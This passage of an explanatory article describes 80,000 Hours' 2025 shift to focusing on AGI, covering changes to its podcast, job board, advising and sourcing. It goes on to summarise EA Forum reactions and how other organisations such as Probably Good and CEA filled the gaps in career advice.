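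Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez told forum readers that only about 12 of the show's 38 episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, which the team thought didn't match the urgency of the issue. The team planned to raise the share to about 80% over the next two years. In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours gave a higher total of 45 main-feed interviews for 2024. Depending on how many of the seven extra interviews were about AI, the share that year was between 27% and 42%. Bowerman put it at about 40% over the last two years, which is plausible if the share was higher in 2023. 80,000 Hours had counted 14 AI episodes by November 2023, in a year with 31 interviews, which suggests that it was. The plan therefore meant at least nearly doubling the 2024 share.

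The team also wanted more output, so 80,000 Hours advertised for another host and a chief of staff to turn the podcast into "a more comprehensive media platform" on AGI. The podcast still covered other subjects. *EA Organization Updates July 2025* (2025) lists an interview with Hugh White on why Donald Trump was abandoning American hegemony, beside one with Toby Ord on AI.

The job board kept its other cause areas, because listing a global health job takes little time away from finding AI jobs. Barnes set a slightly higher standard for these roles and automated more of the selection in global health, climate change and animal welfare. The board would also rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which assesses charities. Bowerman expected it to list fewer of these roles and to cover them less well where no good evaluator existed. Barnes still considered biosecurity, nuclear security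 and work on EA itself relevant if AGI arrived soon.

Advising changed less, because the team had for years favoured applicants interested in AI risk. Advisors would still talk to people working on any of the top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for those whose main interest wasn't AI. By September 2025 the team had become more selective overall, which cut calls by about 20%, and had begun offering calls to people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

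The sourcing team was already focused on AI, so what changed was its speed. In April 2025 it launched an automated service in which a hiring manager fills in a form, a language model draws up a list of candidates and a staff member checks it. A search had taken two to five hours of staff time and could now take as little as five minutes. The team ran 100 searches in the second quarter, compared with 129 in all of 2024, and soon found that its main limit was the number of worthwhile roles.

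80,000 Hours was unsure how the automated lists compared with those made by people. By the end of the year it was putting its development effort into searches that people run with help from AI. According to its *Half-year update*, a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. When it advertised in August 2026 for someone to run its candidate database, 80,000 Hours reported that roughly half the people hired for the roles it searched for had never been in the database, so searching it faster would not have found them.

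80,000 Hours' new articles, videos and sourcing are almost entirely about AGI, if that includes neighbouring subjects such as biosecurity. The podcast is broader, with a fifth of its episodes planned on other subjects, and the job board is broader still, with jobs in fields such as global health. Visitors can still read older articles on subjects such as factory farming, but these will become outdated, and 80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI.

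### Results, the book and the missing signs

In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours judged that the change had "gone well internally". Staff seemed more energetic and excited, and teams had changed their priorities. Engagement hours for the year were already more than double the 2024 total, mainly because of AI in Context. Through its sourcing work, 80,000 Hours had counted 24 cases since 2023 in which someone took a role that probably wouldn't otherwise have been filled, 15 of them so far in 2025. Some of those 15 may have come from earlier searches, since hiring takes time. The other results mostly measure activity and morale, and after six months it was too early to know whether more people were working usefully on AI risk.

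A later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements from the job board. Employers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, but the board was sending them more weak candidates. These figures cover every kind of job, so they don't isolate the effect of the new strategy.

80,000 Hours still went ahead with a new edition of its career guide after the change in strategy. It had agreed in 2024 to publish the book with Penguin Random House, and it continued because the text was nearly ready and would reach people who might later take an interest in AI. Todd wrote the book with the web team's support, and publication was scheduled for late May 2026 under the title *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career that Does Good*. The book keeps the guide's general approach and adds two chapters on AI, one about its effects on the job market and one about why it is the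 most pressing issue.

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked it to make these specific and public. For example, it could promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a certain amount or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030.

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published any such signs. None appear in *Organisational reviews*, its list of published reviews and updates, as of September 2026. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours says only that it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. It also says AI is likely to be able to do most economically valuable mental work by 2040, a deliberately cautious date chosen so that the page won't go out of date quickly.

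In early 2026, 80,000 Hours decided that AGI was more likely to arrive after 2030 than before. It had said that this sort of news about AI's likely path might make it reconsider its strategy. It kept the strategy, and had a decent case for doing so, since a problem this large could still be the top priority if AGI arrived in 2033. But because it hadn't published a threshold in advance, outsiders can't tell how much later it would have to expect AGI before it broadened its work again.

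## How the EA Forum responded, and what 80,000 Hours answered

The announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman received 228 karma on the EA Forum. The two highest-rated comments criticised the decision, although the commenters agreed with much of it. In the top comment, which received 185 karma, Rockwell was convinced that the new direction was valuable, and even excited about it, but deeply sad to lose the old 80,000 Hours. The votes reflect only the views of the Forum's readers, who know EA much better than most of the students 80,000 Hours serves.

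Supporters mostly liked 80,000 Hours' speed and candour. Agustín Covarrubias had worried that large EA organisations would react too slowly to AI. Larks saw the change as a good example of cause-impartiality, which doesn't require backing every cause. David, who objected to the AGI forecast, was still impressed that 80,000 Hours was doing something socially awkward because it thought it was right.

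### Betting on one cause

The second most popular comment, with a score of 158, came from zdgroff, who works on AI full time and, like 80,000 Hours, would guess that it is the most pressing problem. But zdgroff thought this too uncertain for a central EA organisation to focus on AI alone, particularly one that attracts people through a general interest in doing good. To zdgroff, putting existential risk first seemed to require longtermism, and perhaps fanaticism, the willingness to let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh much likelier benefits. zdgroff added that existential risk was not most EAs' top cause, and that about 30% of EAs said they wouldn't have got involved if EA hadn't focused on their top cause. Nor was it obvious to zdgroff that AGI had become more dangerous as timelines shortened, because AI might also take longer to go from human level to far beyond it.

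Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough that prioritising them didn't require fanaticism, though it might require some concern for future people. Koehler thought 80,000 Hours would probably lose part of its audience, but that this was worth it because some careers do so much more good than others. Messinger, who had recently worked at CEA, wanted organisations to act on what they believed, but accepted that the decision could be a mistake because 80,000 Hours might put off its audience, misjudge the size of the risk, or damage the community that future work depends on.

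So the disagreement was less about AI than about what a general organisation should do with its best guess. Koehler pointed out that 80,000 Hours had long prioritised existential risk more than EA as a whole did, while EA kept supporting other work. That is a good defence of specialising, but it depends on others covering the remaining causes.

Others argued about whether caring about existential risk requires longtermism. Robi Rahman cited the blogger Scott Alexander's point that people already care about a risk that might kill them and everyone they know. MichaelDickens answered that caring about existential risk doesn't require longtermism, but making it the top priority probably does. He thought that in the near term, work against factory farming looked much more cost-effective, and that GiveWell's top charities probably did too.

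Greg Colbourn doubted the comparison with GiveWell's charities. He suggested that a campaign to pause AI might buy the world time for a few billion dollars a year, or roughly $1 per year of healthy life. This assumes that people would otherwise die and that the campaign would work. If it had a one in a hundred chance of working, each year of healthy life would cost about $100. Later, under 80,000 Hours and Bowerman's post, Colbourn added that there was nothing longtermist about not wanting to be killed by AI. Another reader agreed, but replied that this didn't show whether the next dollar would do more good there than in animal welfare or global health. MichaelDickens's distinction seems right, and the result of the comparison depends heavily on how likely disaster is and how much one more person can reduce that risk.

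Maxtandy questioned how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, citing a 2022 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated existential risks. Fenwick replied that much had changed since then, and that even in 2022 both groups had expected AI to progress very quickly. Maxtandy answered that if the forecasters already expected fast progress and still thought extinction unlikely, even faster progress should raise their estimates, but perhaps not by much. The objection is fair, because the announcement cited four sources on when AGI might arrive and none on how dangerous it would be.

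Maxtandy also worried about what would happen if people succeeded in keeping control of AI but still wanted meat. A much larger civilisation could then mean far more animal suffering, which Maxtandy thought could be worse than extinction. Fenwick said that 80,000 Hours spoke of "making AGI go well" partly because it was also concerned about harmful values becoming permanent. Jess Binksmith, also of 80,000 Hours, confirmed that the organisation's definition of impact included animals.

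Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, felt that 80,000 Hours was moving away from the idea of EA as a question rather than an ideology. He distinguished between helping people do the most good as they see it and helping them do the most good as you see it. Matt Reardon raised a similar worry in *The soul of EA is in trouble*, arguing that people who fix on one means of doing good can lose sight of the good itself, especially when they also need influence and allies.

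In reply to Reardon, Koehler gave two examples of the analysis continuing. Under its internal strategy, the website was meant to teach readers to think about impact as well as about AI, even though this would make the site more complicated and lose some readers. Bowerman had also spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, such as coups, loss of control and the welfare of digital minds. This is decent evidence that staff were still setting priorities, but only among AI problems.

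### The way into effective altruism

Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a lean version of the broad service and launch the AGI work under another name. The organisation had spent thirteen years building its advice, search rankings and reputation, and smaller projects couldn't replace these quickly. Rockwell added that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the timeline.

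Fenwick agreed about nuclear and pandemic work. 80,000 Hours had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. But it mainly had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and it wanted to be honest about how urgent it thought AI was. Koehler suggested the name "10,000 Hours?" for a second site but leaned against building one because it would take time and need a new audience. When Rebecca Herbst asked whether someone else could take over the non-AI work, Fenwick said there was no separate part of 80,000 Hours to hand over. Another commenter, calebp, preferred the change to the likely alternative, in which most senior staff would leave to start an AI project and 80,000 Hours would continue without them.

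Scarce staff time is a good reason not to run two full services, but it doesn't settle which one should get the name. Both sides wanted the name for its audience. Forumite suggested sharing that audience by letting other groups make episodes for the podcast feed, with 80,000 Hours able to veto any it thought weren't good enough. Rodriguez replied to Forumite but didn't take up the suggestion.

Romain Barbe described how a narrower brand might lose even people who would later support AI work. He had found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good, and would probably have skipped a site about AI. He later translated its career guide into French, co-founded a French organisation that promotes effective giving, and gave the largest share of his donations to AI work. Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours planned to keep presenting itself as a general careers organisation, with AI much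 more prominent, and would test how users reacted. David Reinstein worried instead that if the brand stayed broad, people might think 80,000 Hours was still handling careers in global health and leave the gap unfilled.

The 2024 EA Survey gives some idea of 80,000 Hours' influence within EA. Besides the 59% of respondents who named it as important for getting involved, 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, according to 80,000 Hours. About 16% of respondents first heard of EA through it, as did about 25% of the newest members. 80,000 Hours had sent some respondents to the survey, but excluding them lowers the 59% only to 53%.

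Koehler later guessed that 80,000 Hours' contribution to EA's growth would fall at least slightly. Koehler had already abandoned an update to its article on building EA, but the site would keep linking to the Forum and the newsletter would keep announcing EA conferences. Koehler added that growing EA had never been a target in the five years since Koehler joined. Bowerman told a critic, NickLaing, that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. NickLaing replied that it played an enormous role in doing so anyway. This seems right, and reducing such a large side effect is a real drawback of the decision. Messinger called the loss "definitely a hit" but worth it overall.

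It is still unclear how much the focus on AGI has put people off. Visits to the website fell in the second half of 2025, but 80,000 Hours mainly blames its marketing cuts.

### Where to send undecided students

University groups faced the problem first. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, had always asked people finishing the group's introductory course to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. He already felt uncomfortable presenting this as general advice, and now expected to stop. Another organiser, henryj, said the chance of a call was a strong incentive for students, and that groups would need a new adviser for members who hadn't chosen a cause.

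Neel Nanda thought the new position was a substantial improvement. He said that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was better to state them than to give "the mere appearance of openness". Jason, another commenter, agreed only in part, arguing that an adviser can hold a firm view and still help a client weigh several options, as most therapists are supposed to do. Being honest about steering people doesn't settle how much to steer them, or where Birnbaum should send his students.

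Another organiser asked, *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*. Huon Porteous, who ran the advising team, still encouraged students interested in any of the top problems to apply, though the bar was higher for those not focused on AI. The application took about ten minutes and asked applicants which problems they thought most pressing and which careers they were considering. Porteous thought applying was useful even for people who didn't get a call, but knew rejection could hurt, having once been turned down by 80,000 Hours.

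A reader called huw also worried about young people who might not cope emotionally with working on existential risk. Koehler said that 80,000 Hours had written nothing official on this, but that this concern was one reason not to recommend AI work to everyone. The group organised by Akash gave every newcomer two conversations with a mentor and planned to keep using the career guide.

### Tone and lack of warning

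NickLaing was less upset by the decision than by how 80,000 Hours explained it. NickLaing thought the announcement was warm and upbeat but hardly acknowledged that people working on global health or animal welfare might feel sidelined. It also left out what NickLaing saw as some of the biggest downsides, such as fewer people finding EA. This made a decision that staff had surely considered carefully look poorly thought through. Manuel Allgaier disagreed and found the tone clear and sober.

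Bowerman, who had come into EA through global health, apologised and said he wished he had done more to soften the news. He wished the announcement had sounded more like a comment by Barnes, who was glad of the change but hated living in a world where it felt necessary. Koehler, who had reviewed the draft mainly to make it clear and short, wished it had shown more awareness of the costs. Bowerman still thought NickLaing overstated those costs, because the career guide would stay online and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years.

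In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated (2025), a young group member, objected to the lack of warning and argued that notice would have given other organisations time to prepare. One reader replied that EA institutions had favoured AI for years and that "blatant honesty" about it made things easier for young people. Another doubted that notice would have achieved much beyond reducing the shock. BiologyTranslated was partly persuaded by the case for honesty, but the point about time to prepare is a good one, because Probably Good, the obvious alternative for students with no fixed cause, had paused its own advising when the announcement came out.

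### Critics who wanted AI stopped

Geoffrey Miller supported more emphasis on AI risk but called it "catastrophically naive" to talk of helping the transition to AGI go well. He had seen no good argument that researchers would work out how to control AGI in time, that countries would agree and enforce safety treaties, or that today's children would flourish afterwards. He thought 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies, which then used them to look responsible. The same worry had prompted the 2024 dispute over its OpenAI listings. Miller wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a complete halt.

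Koehler replied that working out how to pause AI would fit the new strategy, but that staff were much less pessimistic than Miller. Koehler thought researchers had a reasonable chance of learning to control AGI, and that AGI might go well without the treaties Miller described. Koehler considered a worldwide halt less likely, given how much money companies could make from the technology.

Colbourn pressed Bowerman on the same question. Bowerman agreed that more time would be very useful, but doubted that anyone could achieve a really effective pause. He said he probably thought disaster was less likely than Colbourn did, and that he didn't have time to discuss it further. Colbourn replied that a pause looked more achievable than safe AGI, and asked why Bowerman's estimate of the risk was lower.

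Neither side made much of a case in the thread. Miller claimed that no credible path existed, but not having seen a good argument for one isn't enough to show that. Colbourn's request was reasonable, though. The chance that AGI can go well affects whether 80,000 Hours should send people into research, policy or a campaign to stop AGI, and its staff gave their conclusions without their reasoning.

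### If AI progress stalls

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI levelled off at something impressive but not transformative. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer, and said this outcome would be bad for its impact but better for the world. Koehler would still feel good about having said what staff believed. SiebeRozendal asked why people worried that being wrong would hurt 80,000 Hours' reputation but didn't consider that being right would help it. This is a fair point, though being right would be less use to a careers service if AI changed everything soon afterwards.

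JWS suggested inviting more thoughtful sceptics onto the podcast, such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. JWS thought outsiders might otherwise suspect that 80,000 Hours had reached a convenient conclusion without understanding the objections.

An anonymous commenter asked how likely 80,000 Hours thought it was that the decision was wrong, and whether it would publish the signs it would watch for. Later, untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to broadening again if AI stalled, partly to reassure people in other causes that the change was reversible. Such a commitment would have been easy to make, but by 2030 the organisation would presumably have lost much of its expertise in other causes, and rebuilding it would take time.

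### Which gap others could fill

Jakob Lohmar set out the case for the old 80,000 Hours in three steps:

1. At least one EA organisation should give career advice across causes.
2. If there should be one, it should be 80,000 Hours.
3. So 80,000 Hours should give career advice across causes.

Jason answered with a matching argument that at least one EA organisation should focus on careers in AI risk, and do it well right now. On this argument, 80,000 Hours should focus on AI risk because it already had the experience and staff to do so sooner than anyone else.

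The first step of each argument is easy to accept, but 80,000 Hours can't follow both conclusions if it can't do both jobs well. Jason suggested asking which job mattered more over the next one to three years, and which one another organisation could take on more easily. Lohmar agreed that this was the trade-off, but thought 80,000 Hours' history and reputation made it especially suited to general advice. That doesn't settle the question, because 80,000 Hours might be the best organisation for both jobs. If the two matter equally, it should take the one that others would do much worse or much later.

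Jason would have liked more notice but thought others could take on general advice, because careers advice doesn't favour a single provider in the way that a shared forum does. In a comment with a score of 131, Oscar Howie of CEA said it would stay "principles-first", promoting EA's way of thinking without tying it to one cause, and he saw opportunities for CEA to fill some of the gaps. But when Ula Zarosa asked whether CEA could quickly set up a general job board and advising service, Robinson, who now ran CEA, said it didn't have the staff and looked to Probably Good instead.

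Probably Good responded a week after the announcement, writing under its *New guides on how to (actually) get a job* (2025) that principles-first career guidance was now needed even more. It reopened its advising calls to people at any career stage and across a range of causes (*Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*). By November it had roughly doubled its advising capacity (*Scaling our one-on-one career advising*, 2025).

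The following May, in *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), Probably Good reported more than 500 calls and more than 85 people helped into new careers over about a year and a half. The number of people helped was 17 times its previous result, which implies that the earlier number was about five. Most of this growth might have happened anyway, because in late 2024 Open Philanthropy had given Probably Good a large grant to expand.

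There were also many smaller advisers. In spring 2025 several of them formed a working group with 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, and Hautala and JDBauman (2025), in *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, listed what each one offered:

| | Focus | People advised per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | AI first, plus other top problems | 1,400–1,600 |
| Probably Good | All causes | about 500 |
| Consultants for Impact | Business consultants | 350–400 |
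| Successif | Experienced people moving into AI safety | 300–400 |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | Farmed animals | 275–300 |

The figures are rough, and a single call counts the same as months of support. But they show that other organisations were already providing some help in both gaps. Successif offered advice on AI safety, though not to students. Animal Advocacy Careers helped 26 people into animal advocacy roles in 2024 and listed over 1,000 opportunities, so people already committed to animals could turn to it. The main options for undecided students were Probably Good and their local or national EA groups.

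The job board took longer to replace. CEA took over a small board for internships and volunteering in early 2025 and decided to add full-time jobs in April 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Hasselblad (2026) explained in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* that the board's old niche dated from when 80,000 Hours covered full-time jobs and focused less on AI safety. Nearly half of the CEA board's visitors used no other popular EA job board. Barnes and Probably Good shared listings with CEA, and the board's monthly visitors rose from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to 7,900 in July 2026. Barnes now recommends 80,000 Hours' board to people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and the others to people who are unsure and want more variety.

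Other organisations have therefore replaced much of the service, but they reach a much smaller audience. Probably Good's job board gets more than 150,000 clicks a year, about a sixth of what 80,000 Hours' board got in 2024. Its newsletter has just over 13,000 subscribers, while 80,000 Hours' had more than 560,000 at the end of 2024. Rockwell's warning that rebuilding that reach would take years has held up better than the fear that students would have nowhere to go.
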